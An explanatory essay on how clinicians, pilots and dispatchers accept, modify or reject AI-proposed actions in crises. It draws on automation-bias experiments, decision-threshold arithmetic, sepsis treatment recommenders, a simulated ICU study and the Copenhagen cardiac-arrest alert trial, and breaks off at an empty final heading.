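# How operators should accept, modify or reject an AI-proposed action in a crisis

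## What an operator decides when a machine proposes an action

Software now proposes urgent actions in hospitals, cockpits, emergency call centres and control rooms, such as a drug dose, a change of course or the dispatch of an ambulance. The operator is the doctor, pilot, dispatcher or controller who must respond. The proposal is the action that the machine recommends or is ready to carry out. The time budget is how long the operator has before a decision comes too late to help. Much of this vocabulary comes from aviation, where psychologists were already running experiments on such decisions in the 1990s.

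One of those experiments put airline pilots in a simulator for a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire. During preparation, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all of them shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who ran the study, also found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been there.

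### The possible answers

A pilot facing that message could do more than accept or reject the proposal. Accepting it meant shutting the engine down, and rejecting it meant flying on. Modifying it might have meant pulling the engine back to idle and watching it. The pilot could also get more information by glancing at the five other indicators, or escalate the question to someone with more knowledge or authority. If the alerting system had been giving false alarms all day, the pilot could switch it off. Modifying, rejecting and switching off are all forms of override, which means doing something other than what the machine proposes or stopping what it has begun.

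*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list of options for people who oversee AI systems: correct an output, halt a process, flag a case, escalate a decision, or retrain or redesign the system. A pilot in mid-flight can't retrain or redesign the system, but the other options still apply. The paper adds that the person must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to do something about it.

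Modifying a proposed action is less familiar than accepting or rejecting it. Operators can do it in two ways, both of which take longer than accepting the proposal. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019), a US Army report, describes planning software that has picked a ground robot to watch a bridge. The robot falls behind schedule while the need to watch the bridge grows. The operator can tell the software to give more weight to speed and then review the revised plan. Or the operator can suggest a different plan, such as redirecting a drone, and have the software work out the consequences.

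### What happens if nobody answers

An operator may also not answer, because they are handling another emergency or because nobody noticed the screen. If the machine needs approval before acting, it does nothing until the operator says yes. If it can act unless vetoed, it waits for a set time and then acts, so silence counts as consent. If it is fully automatic, it acts without waiting, and the operator can at most interrupt or undo what it has started.

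These distinctions go back to the scale of levels of automation proposed in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. SKYbrary, an aviation safety library, carries a version of the scale in an article for air traffic controllers. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it suggests several ways to do the task, ranks them, or recommends just one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves. At level 6 it allows "a restricted time for human veto", then acts if there is none. From level 7 upwards it chooses and acts, and the levels differ in how much it tells the human afterwards.

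Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to pick. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, replies that the scale was meant to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, rather than to guide that choice. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* offers the rule of thumb that full automation often works best when a task needs no flexibility and the system rarely fails. Few crises meet these conditions. A system can also move between levels. Barnes and colleagues mention a defence system in which the authority to shoot down an incoming missile passes from the human to the machine once a deadline expires.

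Medicine has a recent version of the scale. Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, proposes a five-level clinical autonomy gradient:

| Level | Name | Who releases the action |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The clinician, who receives information only |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The clinician, who receives a recommendation |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software prepares the action and the clinician authorises each case |
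| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The software, within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software, with room to adapt its course over time |

At A2, the software begins to prepare actions that are ready to run, such as a completed drug order, and a clinician must explicitly authorise each one. At A3, that case-by-case authorisation is no longer required. A veto window seems to belong at A3 rather than A2, because a doctor who lets a timer run out has not explicitly authorised anything, even if the screen closely resembles one with an approve button. Liu assigns a level to a particular task and action within a particular workflow, not to a product, so the same software could be at A1 for blood pressure drugs and A3 for ordering a repeat blood test.

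Most clinical AI that hospitals can buy is still near the bottom of the autonomy scale. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) uses a different scale, with four levels, and places most commercial clinical products at the lower two, assistive and semi-autonomous. PHTI argues that medicine will get the full value of AI only with more autonomy. Liu treats more autonomy as optional, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a given task.

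### Relying too much and relying too little

The pilots' response to the fire message is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias can produce. Operators commit an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

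Most later citations of these terms refer to an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students flew a crude flight simulation, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a map and a set of gauges and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told this half that the gauges and the map were always right but that the aid could be wrong. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six.

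Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), despite contrary readings on gauges they knew to be correct, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the students working alone. The aid itself was right on 88. Their accuracy had come to roughly match the aid's, which was an improvement on average, but they did much worse than the students working alone when the aid failed. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when both figures were 94%. Their low general trust did not stop them from following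 its instructions. Students who believed the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges tended to make more errors. These were undergraduates earning course credit with nothing at stake, so the results call for some caution, though the airline pilots hardly did better with the engine fire.

Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a machine's advice when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, pairs it with over-reliance, which means accepting advice that is wrong, and sets the goal as telling good advice from bad and acting on the difference. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the machine's recommendation, given that it differs from their own. If a doctor would have ordered the same drug anyway, we can't tell from her acceptance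 how much she relies on the software. A hospital may therefore report a 95% acceptance rate because its doctors trust the software a great deal, or because the software mostly recommends what they would have chosen without it.

Counting errors by outcome can also mislead. Suppose a machine's advice is right 95 times in 100, and a doctor accepts it with no sign that anything is wrong. If this is one of the other five cases, she has made an error of commission, but her decision may still have been sound. To call her biased, we need to know how sure she should have been before acting.

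### How sure the operator has to be

Let p be the probability that the proposal is right. Acting on it gains B if it is right and costs C if it is wrong, both measured against not acting. The expected result of accepting is then pB − (1 − p)C. This is above zero when

p > C/(B + C).

If a missed emergency would be nine times as bad as a false start, B is 9 and C is 1, so the acceptance threshold is 10% and the operator should act on any proposal more likely than that to be right. If the numbers are reversed, as with a drastic treatment for a mild complaint, the threshold rises to 90%. In these terms, the pilots judged in the questionnaire that a lone fire message left p below the threshold for shutting down an engine, but in the simulator they acted as if p were above it.

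In the formula, p is the probability that this particular proposal is right, given everything the operator knows, not the vendor's advertised accuracy. When the operator has only an alarm to go on, p is the positive predictive value, the share of the system's alarms that are true. If the emergency is rare, that share can be very low even when the system catches nearly every real one. Some of the emergency-call and hospital-ward alarms discussed later are examples.

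C depends a good deal on whether anyone can undo the mistake. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu, 2026), a companion article about machines that physically handle patients, divides recoverability into four parts: whether people can detect a failure, whether they can interrupt it, whether they can reverse it or make up for it clinically, and whether its consequences stay within bounds. An infusion that a nurse can stop after a minute has a small C. In Liu's framework, a machine must be competent, and the recoverability of its likely failures then limits what it may do, so even excellent accuracy does not justify an action that nobody can undo. The threshold formula counts recoverability only through C, so any action passes if p is close enough to 1. Which policy is better probably depends on how far one trusts the estimate of p, and Liu presents the framework as a concept that still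 needs testing.

The formula also shows why modifying a proposal is often more than a compromise between accepting and rejecting it. Suppose an invented proposal has B = 6 and C = 6, so the threshold is 50%, and a half dose would bring a gain of 4 if the proposal is right and a loss of only 2 if it is wrong. At p = 0.45, the full dose has an expected value of −0.6 and the half dose +0.7. The operator should reject the proposal when p is below one third, give the half dose when p is between one third and two thirds, and accept in full above that. The half dose is the best choice in the middle range because it keeps two thirds of the possible gain with only one third of the possible loss. There is no such range when a half measure loses most of the benefit and keeps most of the risk, as with half an evacuation.

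### Whether to check first

The analysis so far treats p as fixed, but the operator can often raise or lower it by looking at another gauge, repeating a test or phoning someone. These checks take time, so a further check is worth making only if the expected gain from a changed decision exceeds the harm of the delay. If the operator will do the same thing whatever the check shows, it has no value for this decision, even if it is reassuring.

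In another invented case, B = 10, C = 10 and p = 0.6. Accepting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. With a perfect check, the operator would act only when the proposal is right, which raises the expected value to 6, a gain of 4. With a check that is correct 80% of the time, whether the proposal is right or wrong, the operator would act on a right proposal in 48% of cases and on a wrong one in 8%. The expected value is then 4.8 − 0.8 = 4, a gain of 2 over accepting at once. If each minute of waiting reduces the expected value by 1, the operator should make this imperfect check only if it takes less than two minutes.

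*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information as the reduction in expected loss that someone can achieve by making the best possible use of it. This value can never be negative, because one can always ignore the information. In a crisis, that holds only if the information arrives without delay. By the paper's definition of marginal value, a machine's advice is worth what it adds to what the operator already knows, which may be far less than it would be worth to someone who knew nothing.

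### When the operator and the machine disagree

Suppose a patient needs one of two treatments, labelled A and B, and each is equally likely beforehand to be the right one. The machine is right 90% of the time and proposes A. The operator is right 80% of the time and favours B. How likely is A to be right?

A is right if the machine is right and the operator is wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. B is right if the machine is wrong and the operator is right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Given that the machine and the operator disagree, the probability that A is right is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

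The machine's choice, A, is still more likely to be right, but its probability is 69% rather than the machine's stated 90%. Whether that is high enough to act on depends on how the harm of a wrong treatment compares with the benefit of a right one. If a wrong treatment does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 67% and A just exceeds it, but if it does three times as much, the threshold is 75% and A falls short. The 69% also assumes that A and B were equally likely at the start. If A were the right treatment in only a quarter of such patients, the same disagreement would put its probability at 43%, and the operator's choice would be more likely to be right.

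All of this assumes that the operator's and the machine's errors are independent, and they often are not. Keep the same accuracies, but suppose that a blurred scan or a mislabelled sample tends to mislead both, so that both are wrong in 8% of cases instead of the 2% expected by chance. Then only the operator is wrong in 12% of cases, and only the machine in 2%. When they disagree, the machine is now right 12 times out of 14, or 86%. When they agree on a treatment, they are right 91% of the time, down from 97% with independent errors. The operator cannot tell from the screen whether the errors are independent or shared.

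People and machines often seem to make the same errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the errors of people and language models are correlated, strongly in forecasting questions and more modestly in a set of social science studies. It also reports that prompting the models to think differently from people mostly failed to change this. Neither setting is a crisis, but the likely cause is that people and machines work from the same evidence, as they surely do on a hospital ward.

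Amin and colleagues call it correlation neglect when people treat a machine's advice as independent of their own information, even though both rest on shared evidence. A doctor who has read a worrying test result, and then sees a risk score that already includes it, may count the result twice. In their model, a person who makes this mistake can decide worse with a weak but informative machine than without it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that practising radiologists treated AI predictions as independent of what they knew. The radiologists also gave the predictions too little weight, so the same person can both double-count evidence and under-rely on the machine.

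Facts that only the operator can see can shift the odds toward the operator's choice. The machine's 90% is an average over many cases. If the operator notices that a sensor has come loose, and the machine is right only half the time when that happens, the calculation becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for A against 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for B, and A falls to 20%. Skitka's students faced an extreme case. Their gauges were always right, so the aid was certainly wrong whenever a gauge contradicted it, whatever its record. In the radiology experiment, information about the patient's context improved performance on average, while the AI predictions did not. An operator who wants to override a more accurate machine should therefore be able to name a fact that the machine lacks, because the 69% already accounts for a general feeling of disagreement.

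If there is no such fact, the operator can escalate. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a procedure in which a person and a machine decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. With the accuracies used above and independent errors, their formula gives 92.8% correct decisions, compared with 90% for the machine alone, and requires a second person in only 26% of cases. On six real datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos, the procedure beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, but it did worse than the machine alone on all six. Berger and colleagues attribute this to correlated judgments and to machines that were already more accurate than the people.

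The second person also has to judge independently. In another of Skitka's experiments, some students worked in pairs, with both members watching the same gauges and the same imperfect aid. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. A colleague who reads the machine's proposal before looking at the patient may be closer to the co-pilot in those pairs than to Berger's tiebreaker. In the invented disagreement, an independent tiebreaker who is right 80% of the time raises the chance of a correct decision from 69% to 80%. The operator has to weigh that gain against the minutes it takes to find one.

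## Sepsis treatment in intensive care, where doctors accept part of a recommendation

The half dose in the earlier example has a close counterpart in the intensive care treatment of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors raise it mainly by giving fluid through a drip or a vasopressor, a drug such as noradrenaline that tightens the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Guidelines advise giving fluid first and adding a vasopressor if the pressure does not recover, but they leave room for judgment, and nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient.

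Most sepsis software only warns that a patient may have the condition, and a later section covers those alarms. A few systems also recommend treatment. Even experts looking at the same patient disagree about the doses, so there is no agreed correct dose to compare the recommendations with.

### How the AI Clinician chooses doses

The best known of these systems is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*. They built it with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program uses many sequences of actions and results to learn which action in each situation leads to the best long-term outcome. The program learned only from records of what doctors had done in 17,083 admissions at one American teaching hospital, and it never treated a patient.

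The team cut each stay into four-hour steps, with 48 variables at each step, such as vital signs and blood results. A clustering algorithm sorted these snapshots into 750 patient states. The team divided doses of fluid and vasopressor into five bands each, with zero as the lowest, which made 25 possible pairs. Survival at 90 days earned a reward and death earned a penalty, on a scale from −100 to +100. The program used the records to estimate what tended to follow each pair of doses in each state, then calculated which pair had the highest expected score. The resulting policy is in effect a table that lists one recommended pair of doses for each of the 750 states. The team limited the program to pairs that doctors had given fairly often, so that it could not recommend doses almost nobody had tried.

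The team then estimated how patients would have fared under this policy, without using it to treat anyone. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives most weight to patients whose doctors did what the policy would have done. On 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, the policy scored 84.5 and the doctors' actual treatment scored 56.9. The program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients would have received vasopressor 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to the recommended ones.

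Two problems weaken this evidence. Doctors may give unusual doses because a patient is already doing badly, in which case the distance from the recommended dose is partly a sign of illness rather than a cause of death. The weighting also discards a lot of data. An average stay in the original records lasted about 14 steps. If doctors and the policy had a 90% chance of agreeing at each step, independently of the other steps, only 23% of 14-step stays would match at every step, and those stays would largely determine the result.

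Jeter and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the real doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that scoring this policy excludes every patient who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest. They added that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting from the same flaw, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. That is a reasonable defence of the doses, but the scoring method can still rank an absurd policy above real doctors, so a score of 84.5 is a weak reason to follow the system at the bedside. The same reply described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

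*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) reports that no such system has since reached routine use, citing concerns about bias and a poor fit with how experts decide. *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports difficulties in applying the AI Clinician to data from emergency departments.

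Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used the same weighting method to score a newer model on 6,928 patients. The model did better than doctors on average, but its advantage shrank significantly, and may have reversed, in the cases where doctors most wanted help: patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and patients for whom very different treatments were plausible. There was no such drop in patients who were simply very ill. A doctor who has seen only the overall score would therefore trust the model's proposal too much in the cases where she is unsure herself.

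### Four ways of using the advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, showed the AI Clinician's recommendations to 24 intensive-care clinicians from one American hospital system. They retrained the system on newer records and built a screen that charted the patient's vital signs, blood results and past treatment over time. Each clinician thought aloud while deciding how to treat four real patients from the records. The first case came without advice, and the second came with a text recommendation. For the third, the screen added a chart of the five variables that most influenced how the system classified the patient. For the fourth, it showed five possible treatments ranked by estimated value and colour-coded by how often doctors had chosen each. The researchers picked moments when the system disagreed with what most doctors had done.

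For each of the two treatments, the clinicians could start or increase it, stop or decrease it, or leave it alone. With advice on the screen, they chose the same combination as the system about 42% of the time. Without seeing the advice they did so 33% of the time, so a good part of the agreement would probably have occurred anyway. From the recordings, the researchers distinguished four patterns:

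| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Never let one change a decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took up some parts and refused, altered or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Followed a recommendation completely or not at all, depending on the case |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least some part every time |

The seven who ignored the advice were mostly sure of their plan before they read it. For some of them, the advice still took time and reduced their confidence without changing their decisions. One said the recommendation had made them think harder about starting a vasopressor, but gave the fluid anyway. The three in the "consider" group deferred to the AI when they felt torn, in three of their nine decisions. Both clinicians who always accepted at least part of the recommendation were attending physicians, the most senior grade in the study,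 so reliance was not limited to beginners.

The twelve negotiators made 36 decisions with advice. The advice had no influence on half of these. In 14, they agreed with the system about fluid or about the vasopressor but not both, and in 12 they discussed the recommended amount, usually to reject it. One recommended dose was 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which a clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". The system's fluid bands were low because the researchers had divided the recorded doses into equal-sized groups, and patients had received little fluid in most four-hour periods. But when a dose looked normal, some clinicians were glad to take it. One said that if they agreed with the system on the overall approach, taking its exact amount meant one less decision to make.

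Other clinicians accepted the treatment but not the timing. One thought a small dose of noradrenaline was reasonable but wanted to give fluid first, then add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. Several said they would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours at a time. Many also expected the system to follow the guidelines, and distrusted it when it recommended a vasopressor straight away. The negotiators were more willing to follow a surprising recommendation when the patient seemed stable than when the patient was getting worse, apparently because a mistake would do more harm to a deteriorating patient.

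Eleven of the 24 clinicians said that at the bedside they would collect more information, for instance by doing an ultrasound scan or by raising the patient's legs to see whether extra fluid would help. These checks could give a doctor information that the system lacks, but nobody in the study could examine a patient. The clinicians saw roughly the same data as the system, so when they rejected part of a recommendation, they were relying on their training and general beliefs about fluid rather than on new information about the patient.

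Sivaraman and colleagues regard negotiation as the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, because these clinicians considered several possible treatments. That judgment is about how they reasoned, and the study can't show that negotiators chose better, because nobody knew the right treatment for the four patients. Each person also made only three decisions with AI advice, which is weak evidence for calling anyone an ignorer or a negotiator in general.

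### Taking one dose and refusing the other

The AI Clinician selects its fluid and vasopressor doses together, so a doctor who accepts one and refuses the other gives a treatment it did not recommend. One patient in the study was a 76-year-old woman on a ventilator with low blood pressure. The system recommended more vasopressor and no change in fluid. Most of the attending physicians who saw her without advice wanted more fluid and no change in vasopressor. A doctor who followed the system on one dose and these physicians on the other would increase both or neither, and either plan would differ from what the system recommended and what most physicians wanted.

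Some invented values show how this can go wrong. Suppose the system's estimates for a patient, where higher is better, are:

| | No vasopressor | Vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| **Little fluid** | 50 | 75 |
| **More fluid** | 70 | 65 |

The system recommends little fluid with a vasopressor, a plan valued at 75. The doctor prefers more fluid without a vasopressor, valued at 70. If she is persuaded to give less fluid but still refuses the vasopressor, the patient gets almost no support for blood pressure and the value falls to 50. If she adds the vasopressor but keeps her larger amount of fluid, the value is 65. Both compromises are worse than either complete plan because each treatment partly makes up for the absence of the other. The earlier half dose reduced the risk more than the benefit, but accepting only one of two linked treatments may not.

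The system estimates a value for every pair of doses that doctors had given more than a handful of times in that patient state, so a screen could often show a doctor the value of her modified plan before she orders it. The study's chart of alternatives included five of the 25 pairs. The later section on disaster response discusses software that recalculates a whole plan after each edit.

Delays are harder to handle. A plan to give fluid now and a vasopressor in two hours does not fit into a system that works in four-hour blocks. The estimated benefit of the whole policy also does not apply when doctors follow only parts of it. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), which proposes a newer kind of recommender, points out that benefit depends on the policy over the whole course of treatment, while records show outcomes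 only for the treatments patients received.

Partial acceptance can also lead to a good decision when the recommendation is bad. In a 2026 study, Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 American critical-care physicians four to six difficult sepsis cases each, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per case. Five sepsis experts had rated every option beforehand without seeing any AI advice. Physicians working alone chose a top-rated treatment in 47.1% of decisions. Those who saw a single recommended treatment did so in 56.3%, although always following the recommendation would have produced only 31.8%. The improvement over working alone could be chance (p = 0.077), but these physicians chose top-rated treatments far more often than the AI recommended them.

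Much of that gap came from physicians who matched the recommendation on one treatment and moved one step away from it on the other. The share choosing such a neighbouring plan rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the advice was poor, though this too could be chance, and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. With poor advice, neighbouring plans were also far more likely than more distant ones to be top-rated. Physicians tended to accept the fluid recommendation and adjust the vasopressor.

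That result is encouraging, but the study used only six cases, and whether the best treatment is close to a bad recommendation depends a lot on which cases the researchers pick. Also, while some physicians adjusted bad advice into something better, others followed it exactly. Physicians chose the exact recommended plan 26.8% of the time after seeing it, compared with 8.0% before, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good.

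### Extreme doses on a simulated ward

Researchers at Imperial College London tested whether doctors would stop a plainly dangerous AI recommendation (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). They brought 38 intensive-care physicians into a simulation suite with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a screen for the AI's advice. A member of the team played the nurse. Each physician examined six patients. For each patient, the physician set hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, saw the AI's recommendation, and then set the doses again.

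The researchers had made up all the recommendations, but told the physicians that the tool had done well on past records and had not yet been tested on live patients. Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two were unsafe, meaning that they called for an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both drugs, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. This definition drew on earlier work such as *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which set out four clinical hazards for the AI Clinician. Festor's team acknowledges that such a strict definition may exaggerate how often doctors would stop bad advice. Other experiments have tried the harder test of giving wrong advice that looks plausible.

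At the end of each case, the physicians said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. Operators face the same choice when a system will act unless they veto it. This is a higher bar than disagreement, since a doctor may dislike a dose without thinking it worth stopping. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% given for unsafe recommendations in the paper's abstract also counts physicians who would not have stopped the doses themselves but had asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The researchers assume that the colleague would have stopped them. The 29% doesn't include a similar adjustment, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare with it.

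The refusals of safe advice would matter more on a real ward, where unsafe recommendations should be much rarer than one in three. If 20 out of 1,000 were unsafe, doctors refusing at the same rates would stop about 17 of those and let three through, but they would also stop about 284 safe ones. Most of these refusals might do no harm. A safe recommendation was not necessarily the best one, and the physicians' own doses for the same patient varied widely, so a recommendation within the normal range could still be far from what a particular doctor had in mind. But a hospital would learn little about how often the software was dangerous by counting overrides, since most of them would be refusals of safe advice.

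Doctors could also escalate by asking for a senior or second opinion. They did so in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, 36% after a safe recommendation and 57% after an unsafe one. Junior physicians asked 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior physicians. Unsafe recommendations therefore led doctors to seek help more often, which is useful only if help is available.

In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to reverse the physician's decision about stopping the doses, with little success. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, accepted an unsafe recommendation that they had just said they would stop. Two people are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that a doctor can be persuaded to drop an override.

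Doctors can reject a recommendation and still shift their dose toward it. The physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of cases after seeing the screen. The researchers measured influence as how far a doctor moved from the first dose toward the recommended one, as a share of the gap between them. A doctor who plans 0.10 units of noradrenaline, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18 has moved 20% of the way. This share did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. But the unsafe doses were further from the doctors' own, so the same share could mean a bigger change. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The physicians who moved most also tended to ask for a second opinion.

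The doctors did all of this without time pressure, spending roughly five to seven minutes on each patient with no one else needing attention. On a busy night, a doctor might have no time to think and no senior colleague to call.

### Where the doctors looked

The explanations on the screen were meant to help doctors spot mistakes in the recommendations. They showed how much better the recommended doses scored than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important variables, and the three past patients who most influenced the result. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the 19 physicians whose eye-tracking glasses worked properly.

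The physicians' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation about 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. The physicians rated the explanations as useful overall, at 3.2 out of 4, but those who rated a given type more highly did not look at it more. All four types appeared together, so the study can't show whether one of them alone would have helped.

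The clinicians in the 2023 study also said that explanations made the advice more useful and gave them more confidence, but they agreed with the system about as often with explanations as without. The explanations always came in the later cases, when the clinicians already had some practice with the system, which could account for part of the higher ratings.

The Imperial physicians also did not go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient more often after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. They caught most of the dangerous doses without studying the AI's explanation or rechecking the evidence, probably because they had already examined the patient and settled on their own dose, so an extreme recommendation stood out. A doctor who sees the AI's dose first would not have that comparison and may well stop fewer than 83% of the dangerous doses.

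## Alarms that staff do not follow in emergency calls and on hospital wards

Emergency dispatchers have far less time than the physicians in the Imperial simulation. When a caller reports that someone has collapsed, the dispatcher has to work out from the caller's words whether the person's heart has stopped. If it has, the dispatcher sends help and talks the caller through chest compressions (CPR). Software can monitor the same call and raise an alarm when it detects signs of a possible cardiac arrest, in effect proposing that the dispatcher treat the call as one.

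### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested such software in Copenhagen's emergency medical service, which takes about 130,000 calls a year from a population of 1.8 million. The dispatchers are nurses and paramedics. The software recalculated the probability of an arrest every second, and if this passed a set threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher could ignore the alert, or heed it by immediately sending an ambulance and a second vehicle with a doctor on board. The tool gave no reasons for its predictions, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*

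The trial ran for 16 months from September 2018. The software processed 169,049 calls, only about three quarters of the total, because its servers were often down. It flagged 5,847 of them as suspected cardiac arrests. The researchers randomly divided 5,242 of these calls into two groups. In one group the dispatcher saw the alert, and in the other the system recorded it without showing it. The researchers used the Danish cardiac arrest registry to check which patients had really had an arrest. They left out calls that could not test whether the dispatcher recognized an arrest, such as those in which someone had already started CPR. That left 654 arrests.

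| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Calls with CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The software usually flagged the arrest first, about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised it, but seeing the alert made little difference to dispatchers' speed. They recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the software flagged it when they could see the alert, and 22 seconds after when they could not.

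Across all the calls it processed, the software recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. The trial's result is less surprising than this comparison suggests, because the trial included only arrests that the software had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without alerts, so even if they had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference the trial was designed to detect. By a rough calculation, the observed difference of 2.6 points is compatible with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7, so the alert may have helped a little. The same dispatchers also handled calls with and without alerts, and if they learned something from the alerts they saw, the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

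### What obeying every alarm would have cost

Only 17.8% of the software's alarms were correct, whereas dispatchers were right 55.8% of the time when they suspected a cardiac arrest. The software's figure is low mostly because cardiac arrest is rare. Out of 10,000 calls, about 66 concern an arrest, and the software flags 56 of them. It wrongly flags only 2.6% of the other 9,934 calls, but that adds 258 false alarms, so just 56 of its 314 alarms, or 17.8%, are correct.

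With a positive predictive value of 17.8%, following an alarm is worthwhile under the earlier threshold formula if the benefit of recognising an arrest is more than about 4.6 times (0.822/0.178) the harm of a false dispatch. Most people would probably say the benefit is far greater than that.

But this calculation compares obeying the alarm with sending nobody, when dispatchers had already recognised most of the flagged arrests themselves and sent the full cardiac arrest response to nearly two thirds of the false alarms. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alarm in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, 22 that they missed with the alert on the screen and 32 with it hidden. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full response to patients who were not in cardiac arrest. That is about 28 ambulances for each extra arrest recognised,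 so obeying every alarm is worthwhile only if the benefit of recognising an arrest is at least 28 times the harm of a false dispatch, not 4.6 times.

The extra ambulances might still be worth sending. Over 16 months, 1,519 ambulances is about three a day, and would have increased emergency dispatches by 2.7%. If recognising 20 more arrests saved one life, which is an invented figure, each life saved would require about 560 extra ambulances. On a quiet night these trips might use little more than fuel and staff time, but when every ambulance is busy, a false dispatch may delay help for someone else in danger.

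### Whether the dispatchers were wrong to ignore it

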